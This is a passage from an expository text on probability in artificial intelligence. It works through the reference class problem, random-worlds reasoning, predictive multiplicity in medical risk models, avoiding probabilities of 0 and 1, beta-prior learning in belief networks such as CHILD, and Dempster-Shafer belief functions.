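Neither rule helps with Fred, who smokes heavily and has high cholesterol. Kyburg's system puts his probability of heart disease somewhere between 0 and 1. This answer has some merit. If few people both smoke heavily and have high cholesterol, any share of them could get heart disease without noticeably changing the rate among all heavy smokers or all people with high cholesterol. But the answer doesn't help Fred's doctor decide whether to prescribe the statin.

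Looking for one best class can also waste information. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, discuss a philosophers' example about a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, only 10 of whom paid. Nine of the ten former Boy Scouts there paid, as did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian former Boy Scout there. The probability that he did not pay is 0.99 based on all spectators, 0.1 based on the scouts and 0.33 based on the Canadians. Roth and Tolbert present this as a case with no way to choose which class to use.

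Taken together, the counts show that Alfred certainly paid, although no single class shows this. Nine scouts and two Canadians paid, which would make eleven people if no one were both. Only ten people paid, so one of them must be both a scout and a Canadian, and Alfred is the only person who is.

### Matching belief to chance

In 1980 the philosopher David Lewis proposed a rule that links belief to chance instead of frequency. Chance here means an objective probability that a single event can have, much like a propensity. Lewis called his rule the Principal Principle. If ch(A) is the chance of A, then:

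P(A | ch(A) = x and E) = x

E stands for any other evidence that bears on A only through A's chance. Someone who is sure that a coin has a 0.5 chance of landing heads tomorrow should believe to degree 0.5 that it will, even if it has just landed heads nine times in a row. Information from the future, such as a reliable prophecy of how the coin lands, does not count as E. The rule has the same form as Gaifman's definition of an expert, with chance as the expert.

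Someone who does not know a coin's chance of heads can average over the possibilities. If the coin is fair with probability 0.8 and otherwise has a 0.9 chance of heads, their degree of belief in heads should be 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58.

For Lewis, the chance of an event depends on the laws of nature and the whole history of the world so far, so Fred has one chance of heart disease rather than three. If the laws are deterministic, that chance is 0 or 1. Hospitals don't record this chance, only rates for classes of patients, and Fred's doctor would have to choose a class before treating its rate as his chance. Lewis's principle is most useful for things like coins and lottery machines, whose construction makes the chances fairly obvious.

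### Counting worlds

Bacchus and colleagues avoid choosing a class. Their random-worlds method works as follows:

- List all possible worlds with N individuals. Each world settles which individuals are birds, which of them fly, which one is called Tweety, and so on for every term in the program's vocabulary.
- Cross out the worlds that conflict with the knowledge base.
- Treat the remaining worlds as equally probable. The degree of belief in a statement is the share of these worlds in which it is true.
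- Find the value that this share approaches as N grows, because the real number of individuals is usually large and unknown.

Suppose there are ten individuals, all of them birds, and exactly nine fly. Any of the ten could be the one that does not fly, and any of the ten could be Tweety, which makes 100 possible worlds. Tweety flies in 90 of them, so the degree of belief that Tweety flies is 0.9. This equals the frequency of flying birds, even though no rule required the belief to match the frequency.

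The program now receives the facts that Tweety is a penguin and that no penguin flies. Tweety must therefore be the one bird that does not fly. Ten worlds remain, one for each bird that could be Tweety, and he flies in none of them, so the degree of belief that he flies falls from 0.9 to 0.

Bacchus and colleagues use a looser version, in which birds "typically" fly and penguins "typically" do not, meaning almost all and almost none, within a margin that shrinks towards zero. The probability that Tweety flies is again 0. It stays at 0 if Tweety is yellow, because nothing in the knowledge base connects colour with flight. If birds are typically warm-blooded, the method also concludes that Tweety is warm-blooded, even though he is an exceptional bird in not flying. Many earlier systems for reasoning with words like "typically" had trouble with this inference. Reichenbach's preference for the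 narrower class also follows from the counting, at least in simple cases like these.

When two classes compete, random worlds can combine them. If the classes have rates a and b and hardly any members in common, the degree of belief is:

a × b / (a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b))

The standard example is Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican. If 80% of each group were pacifists, the formula would give a probability of 0.94 that Nixon was one, because membership of each group would be evidence of pacifism. If the program contains only the generalisations that Quakers typically are pacifists and Republicans typically are not, the method gives no answer until someone specifies which is stronger.

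### A hidden prior of one half

The results are much less convincing for Fred. If few people both smoke heavily and have high cholesterol, the formula combines 15% and 9% into 1.7%, which gives him a lower risk with both risk factors than with either one alone. Bacchus and colleagues accept this pattern for a Republican banker. If 20% of Republicans and 20% of bankers are pacifists, they count each figure as evidence against pacifism and put the probability that the banker is a pacifist below 20%.

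Whether 15% is evidence for or against heart disease depends on how common heart disease is. The formula is what Bayes's theorem gives with a prior of 1/2, if smoking and cholesterol are independent both among people who get the disease and among those who do not. Suppose instead that 5% of the whole population gets heart disease. Under the same independence assumption:

odds for Fred = (15/85 × 9/91) / (5/95) = 0.33

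This is a probability of about 25%, which is high enough to justify the statin. A builder who uses random worlds therefore has to include the overall rate, or the method will in effect start from a rate of one half. The same assumption affects another example in the paper. If 10% of animals are birds and 20% of birds are black, the method gives a probability of 0.47 that an arbitrary animal is black, because it assumes that half of the animals that aren't birds are black.

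The starting point also depends on the vocabulary, just as equal priors depended on how one listed the types of hepatitis. If the program has no information about an object, the probability that the object is white is 1/2 when "white" is the only colour term, but 1/3 when the builder divides everything else into "red" and "blue". In another example, the program is told that half of all birds fly and that Tweety is a bird, but is told nothing about Opus. If the terms are "bird" and "flies", the probability that Opus is a bird is 1/2. If they are "bird" and "flying bird", it is 2/3, because there are only three kinds of individual and two of them are birds. The probability that Tweety flies is 1/2 with either vocabulary.

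Bacchus and colleagues find Tweety's case somewhat reassuring. The knowledge base contains a relevant statistic for him but none for Opus, so it may be reasonable that only the answer for Opus is unstable. They also suggest that the choice of vocabulary itself carries information. Switching to another method would not remove the problem, since Halpern and Daphne Koller proved in 1995 that the results of practically every interesting method of going beyond strict logic depend on how the problem is represented.

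A more practical defect is that the method does not learn from samples, at least when the builder describes them in the obvious way. If the knowledge base says that 90% of the birds in a sample fly, random worlds still gives a bird outside the sample a probability of 1/2 of flying, treating the two groups as unrelated. A subjectivist would connect them by judging the birds exchangeable, meaning that the order in which they are observed does not affect the probabilities. Bacchus and colleagues describe a variant in which birds share an unknown tendency to fly, so that seeing some of them fly raises the probability for the rest. Without some such addition, the program could make little use of most medical statistics, because they also come from samples.

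### Whether the personal view escapes

On the personal view, Fred's doctor conditions on everything known about Fred, including his smoking, cholesterol and running, and arrives at one degree of belief. The doctor therefore does not have to choose among the three groups Fred belongs to.

Hájek, in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007), argues that treating probability as personal belief is no real escape from the reference class problem. A subjectivist who accepts any coherent set of beliefs avoids the problem but doesn't explain why anyone should act on those beliefs. If the subjectivist adds that beliefs should fit the known frequencies, they have to specify which frequencies. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, a 2023 reply to the philosopher Jonathan Fuller, similarly argues that calling the numbers degrees of belief leaves open which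 objective facts should constrain them.

Hájek proposes treating every probability as conditional. Fred then has one probability given his cholesterol and another given his smoking, and the two are compatible, just as his distances from two different cities are. This removes the question of which probability is really Fred's, but Hájek concedes that it does not settle which one the doctor should act on.

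Someone building a belief network faces the same problem when deciding which arrows should lead to "heart disease". These arrows determine which facts about a patient the program uses directly, and leaving out family history puts people with and without affected parents in the same class. The network's table of probabilities for heart disease also needs an entry for runners who smoke and have high cholesterol. If the records contain hardly any such people, an expert has to estimate the probability, or the builder has to assume something about how the causes combine.

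The personal view therefore mostly moves the problem to choosing what to condition on and estimating probabilities for combinations that nobody has counted. It still improves on an interval from 0 to 1, because Fred's doctor gets a usable number and a colleague who thinks that smoking and cholesterol are worse together than separately can see which estimate to change.

### Equally accurate models

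Statistical models trained on large sets of records also depend on a choice of reference class, though less visibly, because they treat some patients as similar and others as different. Two models can group patients differently and be equally accurate overall, yet give different predictions for the same patient. Computer scientists call this predictive multiplicity.

Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained 1,500 neural networks to classify medical images. For each combination of network design and image collection, they trained 50 copies that differed only in the random starting values of their last layer. In the main experiments, with two exceptions, statistical tests found no significant differences in accuracy between the copies. But the copies sometimes disagreed about the same patient, on 1.2% of blood-cell images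 with one design and on 50% of breast ultrasounds with another.

These figures are about diagnoses, not probabilities, and an image counted if at least one of the 50 copies gave a different diagnosis. The tests were also not very sensitive, since copies that passed as equally good could differ in measured accuracy by as much as 16 percentage points. Even so, some patients' diagnoses depended on a random number unrelated to them. Lockfisch and colleagues recommend running several copies and sending cases where the copies disagree to a human expert.

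Risk scores show the same effect. *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, a study of blood clots in the deep veins, compared five models that separated patients with clots from patients without them about equally well. The models gave the same individuals markedly different risks, even though they used only a few facts about each patient. In Britain, *Do population-level risk prediction models that use routinely collected health data reliably predict individual risks?* (2019) examined QRISK3, a calculator for cardiovascular risk. Many patients' risks changed substantially once the researchers took into account differences between general practices, since a patient's practice is one more class to which the patient belongs.

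*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026), however, found that many similarly accurate models of whether prisoners would reoffend need not disagree severely about individuals. Where they do disagree, the study proposes giving each prisoner the lowest risk that any model assigns. This gives the prisoner the benefit of the doubt, but the lowest of several estimates will tend to be too low, so the scores should not be read as frequencies.

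Roth and Tolbert show that more data can reduce large disagreements between models. Suppose two models estimate patients' risk of returning to hospital, and for a group of 1,000 patients one predicts an average risk of 30% and the other 10%. They cannot both be right about this group. If 240 of the 1,000 return, the lower predictions are 14 percentage points too low on average. Raising each of them by 14 points reduces that model's average squared error in the group by 0.14², or about 0.02. Lowering the other model's predictions by 6 points also reduces its error.

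The procedure then repeats with another group on which the models disagree. Each correction reduces the squared error, which cannot fall below zero, so the process must end. By then the two models nearly agree about nearly everyone. Roth and Tolbert estimate that it would take about 34,000 records to bring two fairly good models within 5 percentage points of each other for 95% of people. A large hospital system could supply that many, but there may never be enough for a rare disease.

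The method works because one can count the rate in a group of 1,000 patients. It does not help with Fred as an individual, as Roth and Tolbert acknowledge, and two models that agree about him may both have put him in an unhelpful class. The statistician Philip Dawid asked in 2017 whether the actress Angelina Jolie, whose doctors had put her risk of breast cancer at 87%, was right to regard this as her individual risk. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) answers that she was, as long as one understands that the 87% was constructed with a particular model rather than discovered as a property of the event.

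## What 0, 1 and the values between them commit a system to

A woman whose risk of breast cancer is 87% may still stay healthy. If a program gave her risk as 100%, a subjectivist would conclude that she could not stay healthy, but someone who reads probabilities as limiting frequencies would not.

### The scale as belief

Someone who gives a statement a probability of 1 would bet on it at any odds, even staking a house to win a cent. At 0.99, they would risk at most 99 euros to win 1. Someone who gives the statement a probability of 0 has ruled it out, and would give away a ticket that pays out if it is true.

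The philosopher Timothy Williamson illustrates certainty about a statement with a person who, for a penny, agrees to be tortured if it is false. Easwaran (2014), in *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences*, replies that the example would count equally against probabilities very slightly below 1, because people avoid risking extreme losses. Bets with small stakes are therefore a better guide to how probable someone thinks a statement is.

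A probability of 0.5 or 0.99 measures uncertainty about a statement that is either true or false. Membership in a fuzzy set instead measures degree of truth, so a temperature of 38.2°C might count as a high fever to degree 0.4 even if nobody doubts the thermometer. Cheeseman (1985) suggests in *Probabilistic vs. Fuzzy Reasoning* that fuzzy methods seemed necessary only because people read probabilities as frequencies.

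### The scale as frequency

In a finite group, a frequency of 1 means that there were no exceptions, but an endless series can have a limiting frequency of 1 and still contain exceptions. Suppose a test fails only on trials whose numbers are perfect squares (1, 4, 9, 16 and so on). It fails 10 times in the first 100 trials, 100 times in the first 10,000 and 1,000 times in the first million, so the share of failures falls from 10% to 1% to 0.1%. That share approaches 0 as the trials continue, so the test works with probability 1 even though it fails infinitely many times.

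Von Mises would not have called this series a collective, because a gambler who bet on failure at every perfect square would always win. But *Roots of Randomness* explains that an event with probability 0 can occur infinitely often in one of his collectives, and he accepted this for failures at unpredictable places. The mathematician Per Martin-Löf found this counterintuitive and held that an event whose frequency tends to 0 is impossible.

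The records used to build an expert system are always finite, so a frequency of 1 means only that no exception has appeared in them so far, and the next patient may be one.

### Why a belief of 0 or 1 never moves

If the prior P(H) is 0, Bayes's theorem gives:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × 0 / P(E) = 0

If the prior is 1, P(not H) is 0, so P(E) equals P(E | H) and the posterior is still 1 for any evidence with a positive probability. By contrast, three independent findings, each with a likelihood ratio of 1,000, raise a hypothesis from prior odds of one to a million to odds of 1,000 to 1.

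In *Making Decisions*, Lindley advises the reader to "leave a little probability for the moon being made of green cheese" (quoted in Statistics How To, *Cromwell's Rule*). One in a million is enough, but if the probability is zero, even an army of astronauts bringing back samples of the cheese could not change one's mind. *The Philosophy of Statistics* (Lindley, 2000) states Cromwell's rule formally: P(A | B) = 1 only if A is a logical consequence of B. The rule is named after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 urged the Church of Scotland to "think it possible you may be mistaken" (Understanding Uncertainty, *Cromwell's Law*).

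Philosophers call a similar condition regularity. In Easwaran's version, rational people give probability 0 only to what they have ruled out. This is less strict than Lindley's rule, because people can be certain of things that logic doesn't guarantee. It is still stricter than coherence. Someone who gives probability 0 to a possible event would be willing to give away a ticket that pays if the event happens. They may lose by this and cannot gain, but the loss is not certain, so there is no Dutch book.

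Some philosophers think accepting such a bet is irrational enough to establish regularity. Easwaran replies that a person's probability need only commit them to bets at prices better than that probability, and can leave open whether they bet at exactly that price. The ordinary Dutch book argument still works, because an opponent can make each price slightly better and be sure of a profit. The argument for regularity fails because it depends on a bet at a price of exactly 0.

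Regularity is also hard to maintain when there are infinitely many possibilities. Suppose a quantity could be any positive whole number, and someone considers all of them equally probable. Each number's probability has to be 0, because any larger value would push the total above 1. At one in a million, the probabilities of the first two million numbers would add up to 2. Unequal probabilities solve this case, since 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to 1, but they don't help with the points on a continuous line. At most ten points can have a probability of 1/10 or more, at most a hundred can have 1/100 or more, and so on. All the points with a probability above 0 could therefore be numbered first, second, third and so on. The points on a line can't all be numbered this way, so some must get 0.

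David Lewis and Brian Skyrms proposed giving such points infinitesimal probabilities, which are greater than 0 but smaller than any positive real number. Easwaran objects that people's beliefs don't contain distinctions this fine. Parker (2012) adds in *More Trouble for Regular Probabilities* that merely shifting or turning a set of possibilities can then change its probability.

This problem rarely affects people who build expert systems. A program that records temperatures from 30.0 to 45.0 degrees in steps of a tenth has 151 possible values, and each can have a positive probability. Pruss (2021) argues in *A Classical Way Forward for the Regularity and Normalization Problems* that philosophers' favourite cases, such as endless coin tosses, do not come up in scientific practice, and that ordinary probabilities can handle the other cases that do. Cromwell's rule is very easy to follow for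 a finite list of diseases and findings.

### No rash in 40 patients

Builders usually break the rule by accident. Suppose a hospital has records of 40 patients with a certain disease, none of whom had a rash. A builder who uses the observed share enters P(rash | disease) = 0 in the table. The program then excludes the disease in every patient with a rash, whatever else the doctor observes. Even if the other findings have raised the probability of the disease to 99.6%, or odds of 250 to 1, entering the rash reduces it to 0.

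Forty records cannot support such a conclusion. If 5% of patients with the disease get a rash, the chance of seeing none in 40 is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%. A common remedy is to add one imagined patient with a rash and one without:

(0 + 1) / (40 + 2) = 1/42, or about 2.4%

Suppose that 20% of patients without the disease have a rash. The likelihood ratio is then about 0.12, so the rash lowers the odds of the disease from 250 to 1 to about 30 to 1, which is still a probability of 97%. An entry of 1 needs the same treatment. If all 40 patients had a fever, the table should contain 41/42 instead of 1, because a 1 would make the program exclude the disease in anyone without a fever.

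The two imagined patients amount to a prior, and other priors would give other numbers. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* discusses a new contrast agent (a substance that makes organs easier to see on a scan) that caused no serious reaction in its first 167 patients. The estimate of the risk that best fits the data is 0, and a rule of thumb puts the upper limit, with 95% confidence, at 3/167, or 1.8%. The paper questions whether either figure is right for choosing between the new agent and the old, and recommends specifying a prior. Adding two imagined patients would give 1/169, or 0.6%.

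Zeros do more harm when there are many of them. Suppose that 50 different findings each occur in 2% of patients with the disease, independently of one another. On average, about 22 of the findings will be missing from 40 records and get an entry of 0. About 36% of future patients with the disease will have at least one of those 22, and the program will rule out the correct diagnosis for all of them. If every disease on the list has a zero for at least one of a patient's findings, P(E) is 0 as well, and the program can't give an answer because Bayes's theorem gives 0/0.

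### Where 0 and 1 belong

Some probabilities of 0 and 1 are correct. If a program defines a fever as a temperature of at least 38.0°C, then a fever has probability 1 given a temperature of 38.5°C and 0 given 37.2°C. Likewise, the probability that a blood sample contains both exactly one organism and exactly two is 0. No patient could refute these probabilities, because they follow from the meanings of the words.

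A 0 is less safe for facts about bodies. A system that gives prostate cancer a 0 for anyone whose record says "female" could wrongly rule it out if someone typed the wrong letter, or if the patient is a trans woman, who will usually have a prostate. To allow for typing errors, a builder can give a 0 to the combination of two facts that exclude each other, but give the report of each fact a small chance of being wrong, as CHILD does with reports from other hospitals.

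Arbital's *Empirical probabilities are not exactly 0 or 1* mentions people who would extend Cromwell's rule to logical facts. A program that followed this advice would be incoherent, though they have a point that its builder can make mistakes in logic.

### Treating the nearly certain as certain

When every probability is 0 or 1, probability theory reduces to ordinary logic. If P(A) = 1 and P(B | A) = 1, then P(B) = 1, which corresponds to inferring B from "A" and "if A, then B". Logic takes less work because one valid proof establishes a conclusion, whereas a probability calculation, as Cheeseman points out, has to combine all the relevant lines of evidence.

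A purist who accepts only logical truths as certain could never apply logic to anything in the world. In his defence of probability, Cheeseman compromises by treating a statement as certain once its probability is close enough to 0 or 1 to be "beyond reasonable doubt". This is sensible for a few statements at a time, but risky for many at once.

Edgington (1995), in *The Logic of Uncertainty*, asks what someone should think about the conclusion of a valid argument when its premises are only probable. The conclusion can be false only if at least one premise is false, so by the rules of probability, its probability of being false is at most the sum of the premises' probabilities of being false. With ten premises at 99% each, the conclusion is at least 90% probable. With a hundred, the sum is 1, so the limit is useless. If the hundred premises are independent, the probability that all of them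 are true is 0.99¹⁰⁰, about 37%. A program that had rounded each premise up to 1 would report the conclusion as certain.

Rounding low probabilities down to 0 can produce a contradiction. Suppose a patient certainly has one of 200 rare diseases, all equally probable. Each has a probability of 0.5%, so a program that treats anything below 1% as false will rule out all of them. A builder who uses Cheeseman's shortcut should therefore keep the original probabilities and return to them when a chain of reasoning gets long or its conclusions conflict.

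### Evidence that is itself uncertain

Updating by Bayes's theorem gives the evidence E a probability of 1, but often nobody is that sure of it. Jeffrey, in *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, borrows an example from Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell about a recording of Shakespeare. The reader is either Laurence Olivier or John Gielgud, and a listener thinks each about equally likely. After hearing the voice, the listener is 90% sure that it is Gielgud. Something in the sound justified the change, but the listener cannot put it into a sentence and give that sentence probability 1.

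Jeffrey's rule takes the new probability of E as given and averages over the two possibilities:

new P(H) = new P(E) × P(H | E) + new P(not E) × P(H | not E)

When the new P(E) is 1, this is ordinary conditioning. In the diagnosis worked at the start, the disease had a probability of 15.4% after a positive test and about 0.1% after a negative one. Suppose that the test strip shows a faint line, and that a technician who has looked at it is 70% sure that the result is positive:

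new P(disease) = 0.7 × 0.154 + 0.3 × 0.001 = 0.108, or about 11%

The rule is correct only if the observation leaves P(H | E) and P(H | not E) unchanged. A faint line meets this condition if it is evidence about the disease only because it is evidence about the test result. If the patient's ill appearance partly influenced the technician's reading, the condition fails, because that appearance is evidence of the disease whatever the test shows.

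The program also has to ask for the right number, because a technician who answers "70%" to "how sure are you?" could be giving a final opinion or judging only the line. Jeffrey's rule requires the final opinion, which should already allow for the fact that fewer than 6% of these tests are positive. A technician who judges only the line may mean that such a line is 70/30 times as probable with a positive result as with a negative one. This likelihood ratio of 2.3 raises the probability of a positive result from 5.85% to about 13%, and that of the disease to only 2%.

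## How much evidence stands behind a number

A doctor is choosing between two drugs. One has cured 500 of the last 1,000 patients, and nobody has tried the other. A program may give each drug a 0.5 probability of curing the next patient, and the doctor can't tell from these numbers that one is based on a thousand cases and the other on none. In the early 1980s, this was a common reason for looking beyond probability in artificial intelligence. Cheeseman quotes Thomas Garvey and two colleagues, who wrote in 1981 that a single probability usually overstates what is known.

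A frequentist can report a 90% interval of about 47% to 53% for the first drug and decline to give a number for the second. A doctor who treats probability as personal belief has a probability that each drug will cure the next patient, and the two probabilities can be equal. But ten failures in a row would barely lower the doctor's probability for the first drug, while the same run would greatly lower it for the second.

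### A belief about an unknown frequency

De Finetti thought that probabilities exist only as people's beliefs, so he had to explain what an unknown true cure rate could be when we say that the doctor knows the first drug's rate fairly well and has no idea of the second's. He started from the judgement that the patients are exchangeable, which means that the probability the doctor gives to any list of results depends only on how many cures it contains, not on their order. "Cure, cure, failure" is then as probable as "failure, cure, cure".

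Exchangeable results need not be independent. Suppose the doctor thinks that a drug cures either 80% of patients or 20%, and gives each possibility a probability of 1/2. Then:

P(first two patients cured) = 0.5 × 0.8² + 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.34

A cure followed by a failure has the same probability, 0.16, as a failure followed by a cure, so the order makes no difference. But the first result is evidence about the second. After one cure, the probability of another rises from 0.5 to 0.34 / 0.5, or 0.68. A program can learn from a sample in this way, which the simple form of the random-worlds method did not allow.

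Around 1930, de Finetti proved that anyone who judges an endless series exchangeable must have beliefs of this kind. For any particular list of n results with k cures:

P(list) = the average of pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

The average runs over all the values that p, the limiting share of cures, might have, weighted by the person's beliefs about p.

To see why, imagine N patients, of whom K will be cured. If they are exchangeable, every arrangement of the K cures is equally probable. The first n results are like n balls drawn, without putting any back, from an urn with N balls, K of them red. When N is huge compared with n, putting the balls back would make almost no difference, so each result is a cure with probability K/N, whatever the others are. The doctor doesn't know K and has to average over its possible values. As N grows, K/N approaches the limiting share of cures.

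With this theorem, a subjectivist can talk about an unknown frequency, and be more or less sure of it, without believing in probabilities outside people's heads. The theorem requires a series that could go on indefinitely. If an urn holds one red and one black ball, and both are drawn without replacement, the orders red-black and black-red each have a probability of 1/2, so the two draws are exchangeable. But two reds are impossible. Under the theorem, their probability would be the average of p², where p is the unknown frequency of red, and that average is zero only if p is certainly zero, in which case no ball would be red.

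Judging patients to be exchangeable can also be a mistake. If the hospital doubled the dose halfway through the period the records cover, the doctor should treat patients as exchangeable only within each dose. Von Mises's check, comparing the earlier half of the records with the later half, is useful to a subjectivist too.

### Imagined cases

The doctor still has to give weights to the possible values of p. The usual choice is a beta distribution, which has two settings, a and b, and gives each value of p a weight proportional to:

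pᵃ⁻¹ × (1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹

After s cures and f failures, Bayes's theorem multiplies each weight by pˢ × (1 − p)ᶠ. The exponents add up, so the result is another beta distribution, with a + s in place of a and b + f in place of b. The probability that the next patient is cured is the average of p:

P(next cure) = (a + s) / (a + b + s + f)

So a and b act as counts of cures and failures that the doctor has only imagined. In the earlier example, adding two imagined patients kept a rash from ruling out a disease. That is the same as using a beta distribution with a = b = 1, which gives all values of p the same weight.

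Suppose two experts disagree about a drug. One says 0.8 and the other 0.3, and each opinion has the weight of ten cases:

| | First expert | Second expert |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined cases | 8 cures, 2 failures | 3 cures, 7 failures |
| Before any data | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| After 9 cures in 20 patients | 17/30 = 0.57 | 12/30 = 0.40 |
| After 450 cures in 1,000 patients | 458/1,010 = 0.453 | 453/1,010 = 0.449 |

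The gap between them shrinks from 0.5 to 0.17 and then to 0.005, because the imagined cases make up a third of the total after 20 patients and only 1% after 1,000. The experts also become surer. If m is the average of p, its standard deviation, a measure of how far p is likely to be from m, is:

standard deviation = √(m × (1 − m) / (a + b + 1))

For the first expert, this falls from 0.12 to 0.09 after 20 patients, and to 0.016 after 1,000.

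Data don't always bring experts' estimates closer together. After 450 cures in 1,000 patients, an expert whose initial 0.8 has the weight of 10,000 cases will still say 0.77, and one who is certain of 0.8 will never change the estimate. Experts can also disagree about which patients are exchangeable. Suppose that 400 of the 450 cures were among the first 500 patients. If an expert whose initial 0.8 has the weight of only 10 cases thinks that a resistant strain then arrived and counts only the last 500 patients, the estimate for the next patient is 58/510, or 11%. An expert who starts from the same estimate and weight but counts all 1,000 patients says 45%.

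The most troublesome disagreements are those that the data cannot resolve. In the diagnosis example at the start, 1% of people had the disease, and 5.85% tested positive. Another expert might think that 5% have the disease and that the test wrongly flags only 1.4% of the healthy, which also makes 5.85% test positive. If the hospital records test results but never finds out who was sick, even a million records will not settle this disagreement, which matters because a positive result means a 15% chance of disease for one expert and 77% for the other.

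### Tables that learn

David Spiegelhalter and Steffen Lauritzen applied the method to belief networks in 1990. Each row of each table starts with its own imagined cases, and each real case adds 1 to the matching count. For variables with more than two values, the method uses the Dirichlet distribution, an extension of the beta distribution with one count for each value.

For CHILD, Spiegelhalter and colleagues worked out the number of imagined cases from ranges that the expert gave along with each estimate. In one of the six conditions, the expert thought that 10% of babies would have the thickened heart chamber, with a range of 5% to 20%. Spiegelhalter and colleagues took half the width of the range, 0.075, as the standard deviation. Solving the formula above for the number of cases gives:

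a + b = 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.075² − 1 = 15

The expert also gave a range of 70% to 99% for the share of babies without the thickening. This is wider than the 80% to 95% implied by the first range, and is equivalent to evidence from only about 3.3 cases. Spiegelhalter and colleagues used this smaller number of cases because they wanted the expert to give the program an initial estimate that real cases could soon correct. A single baby with the thickening would raise the estimate from 10% to about 30%.

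Birth asphyxia, a lack of oxygen during birth, shows how quickly a table can change. For babies who had suffered it, the expert gave a probability of 20% to persistent foetal circulation, in which the blood keeps flowing much as it did before birth. The whole row had the weight of 4.25 cases, 0.85 of them with this condition. The hospital's records contained 31 such babies, and 19 of them had it:

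(0.85 + 19) / (4.25 + 31) = 0.56

When Spiegelhalter and colleagues ran 168 real cases through the program, learning started to improve its predictions after about 25.

Counting is harder when a case is incomplete. The hospital usually hears a report about the thickening but doesn't learn whether the thickening is there. The correct result is a weighted mixture of two distributions, one for each possibility, and the mixtures get more complicated with every such case. A simple shortcut, fractional updating, adds 0.7 to one count and 0.3 to the other if the probabilities are 70% and 30%. But this can add weight without any evidence. If a table starts with one imagined baby of each kind and the program learns nothing about the next baby, the shortcut adds 0.5 to both counts, and the row now has the weight of three cases instead of two. *aHUGIN* (2013), about a system whose networks adapt as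 cases arrive, describes a better approximation. It replaces the mixture with a single Dirichlet distribution and takes the mixture's spread into account.

To diagnose the next baby, the program uses only the current average in each row of the table. The number of cases behind that average affects how the table will change later.

### One draw or two

Cheeseman explains why a single number is often enough with a black box that puts out a string of digits. Before seeing any, he gives a 7 a probability of 0.1. He then sees 10,000 digits, with 1,000 of each kind in no noticeable order, and still gives the next 7 a probability of 0.1. What has changed is how much he expects further digits to alter his opinion. The standard deviation, very large at first, is now about 0.003. (If he had started with one imagined digit of each kind, it would have been 0.09.)

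In Cheeseman's view, someone who has to decide without being able to get more evidence needs only the probability. He compares it to a centre of gravity, which can represent a whole body in mechanics. If more evidence is available, the standard deviation helps to show whether it is worth getting.

Lindley (1981), in *Reply to Shafer*, takes the same position with an urn of red and black balls, and adds an exception. Someone wins a prize if a ball drawn at random is red. In one urn, exactly half the balls are red. In the other, the share p is unknown, but averages 1/2 over the person's beliefs. The probability of winning is 1/2 with either urn, and Lindley considers it incoherent to prefer the first, as people in experiments do. Now suppose that the prize is for drawing two balls of the same colour, from an urn so large that the first draw doesn't affect the second. With the first urn the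 probability is still 1/2. With the second, it is the average of p² + (1 − p)²:

P(same colour) = 1/2 + 2 × (standard deviation of p)²

If all values of p have the same weight, this comes to 2/3, so the less familiar urn is the better bet.

All this assumes that people have a distribution for p, even for a drug that nobody has tried. Giving every cure rate the same weight is also a definite opinion. It implies, for instance, a 10% probability that the drug cures more than 90% of patients, and the doctor may have no evidence for this.

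### Belief that stays uncommitted

The American statistician Glenn Shafer wanted a measure that would not force people to invent such opinions. He built on Arthur Dempster's work from the 1960s and published the theory of belief functions in a 1976 book. Researchers in artificial intelligence took it up in 1981, usually under the name Dempster-Shafer theory.

Shafer (2013), in *Probability Judgment in Artificial Intelligence*, first presented in 1985, gives an example about an acquaintance who says that the streets outside are slippery. From experience, 80% of his announcements are truthful reports of what he knows, and 20% are careless remarks made without any regard for the truth. If he is being truthful, the streets are slippery. If he is being careless, they may or may not be. Shafer's degree of belief in a statement is the total probability of the possibilities that guarantee it:

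- Belief that the streets are slippery: 0.8
- Belief that they are not: 0
- Uncommitted: 0.2

The two beliefs don't have to add up to 1. Before anyone has spoken, both can be 0, which represents having no evidence. A lot of evenly balanced evidence would instead make each belief nearly 0.5.

A Bayesian needs two more numbers, the prior probability p that the streets are slippery and the probability q that a careless remark happens to be true:

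P(slippery | announcement) = (0.8p + 0.2pq) / (0.8p + 0.2pq + 0.2(1 − p)(1 − q))

If p is 5%, the answer is 32% when q is 50% and 72% when q is 90%. Shafer thinks q is often the weaker input, because people usually know something about the weather but have little idea how often careless remarks turn out to be true.

He combines evidence by Dempster's rule. Suppose that a thermometer with a 99% chance of working shows a temperature at which ice cannot form on busy streets. If its condition has nothing to do with the acquaintance's honesty, one can multiply the probabilities. The two sources contradict each other, so they can't both be right. The rule drops that combination and scales the others up until they add up to 1:

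| Acquaintance | Thermometer | Before | After | Streets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | Working | 0.792 | 0 | Impossible |
| Truthful | Broken | 0.008 | 0.04 | Slippery |
| Careless | Working | 0.198 | 0.95 | Not slippery |
| Careless | Broken | 0.002 | 0.01 | Either |

Belief that the streets are slippery falls from 0.8 to 0.04, belief that they are not rises to 0.95, and 0.01 stays uncommitted. For two independent witnesses who agree, the rule gives the formula that George Hooper published in 1699. If one is reliable with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.5, belief in what they say is 1 − 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.9. MYCIN used the same formula to combine two rules supporting the same conclusion.

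Dempster's rule gives different answers if the sources are connected. In Shafer's variation, the acquaintance often sees the thermometer and has a 90% chance of being careless when it is broken. Belief in slippery streets then falls to 0.005. The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld criticised the rule in *Statistical Evidence and Belief Functions*, arguing that Bayesian theory at least has the machinery to decide whether evidence is independent. Shafer replied in *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40* (2016) that conditioning rests on a similar judgement, that how someone came to learn a fact has no bearing on the question. This is a fair point, because if a technician telephones only about positive tests from patients who look ill, a physician who conditions on "the test was positive" has left something out. But a Bayesian can add the technician's habit to the model as another variable and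 see what difference it makes.

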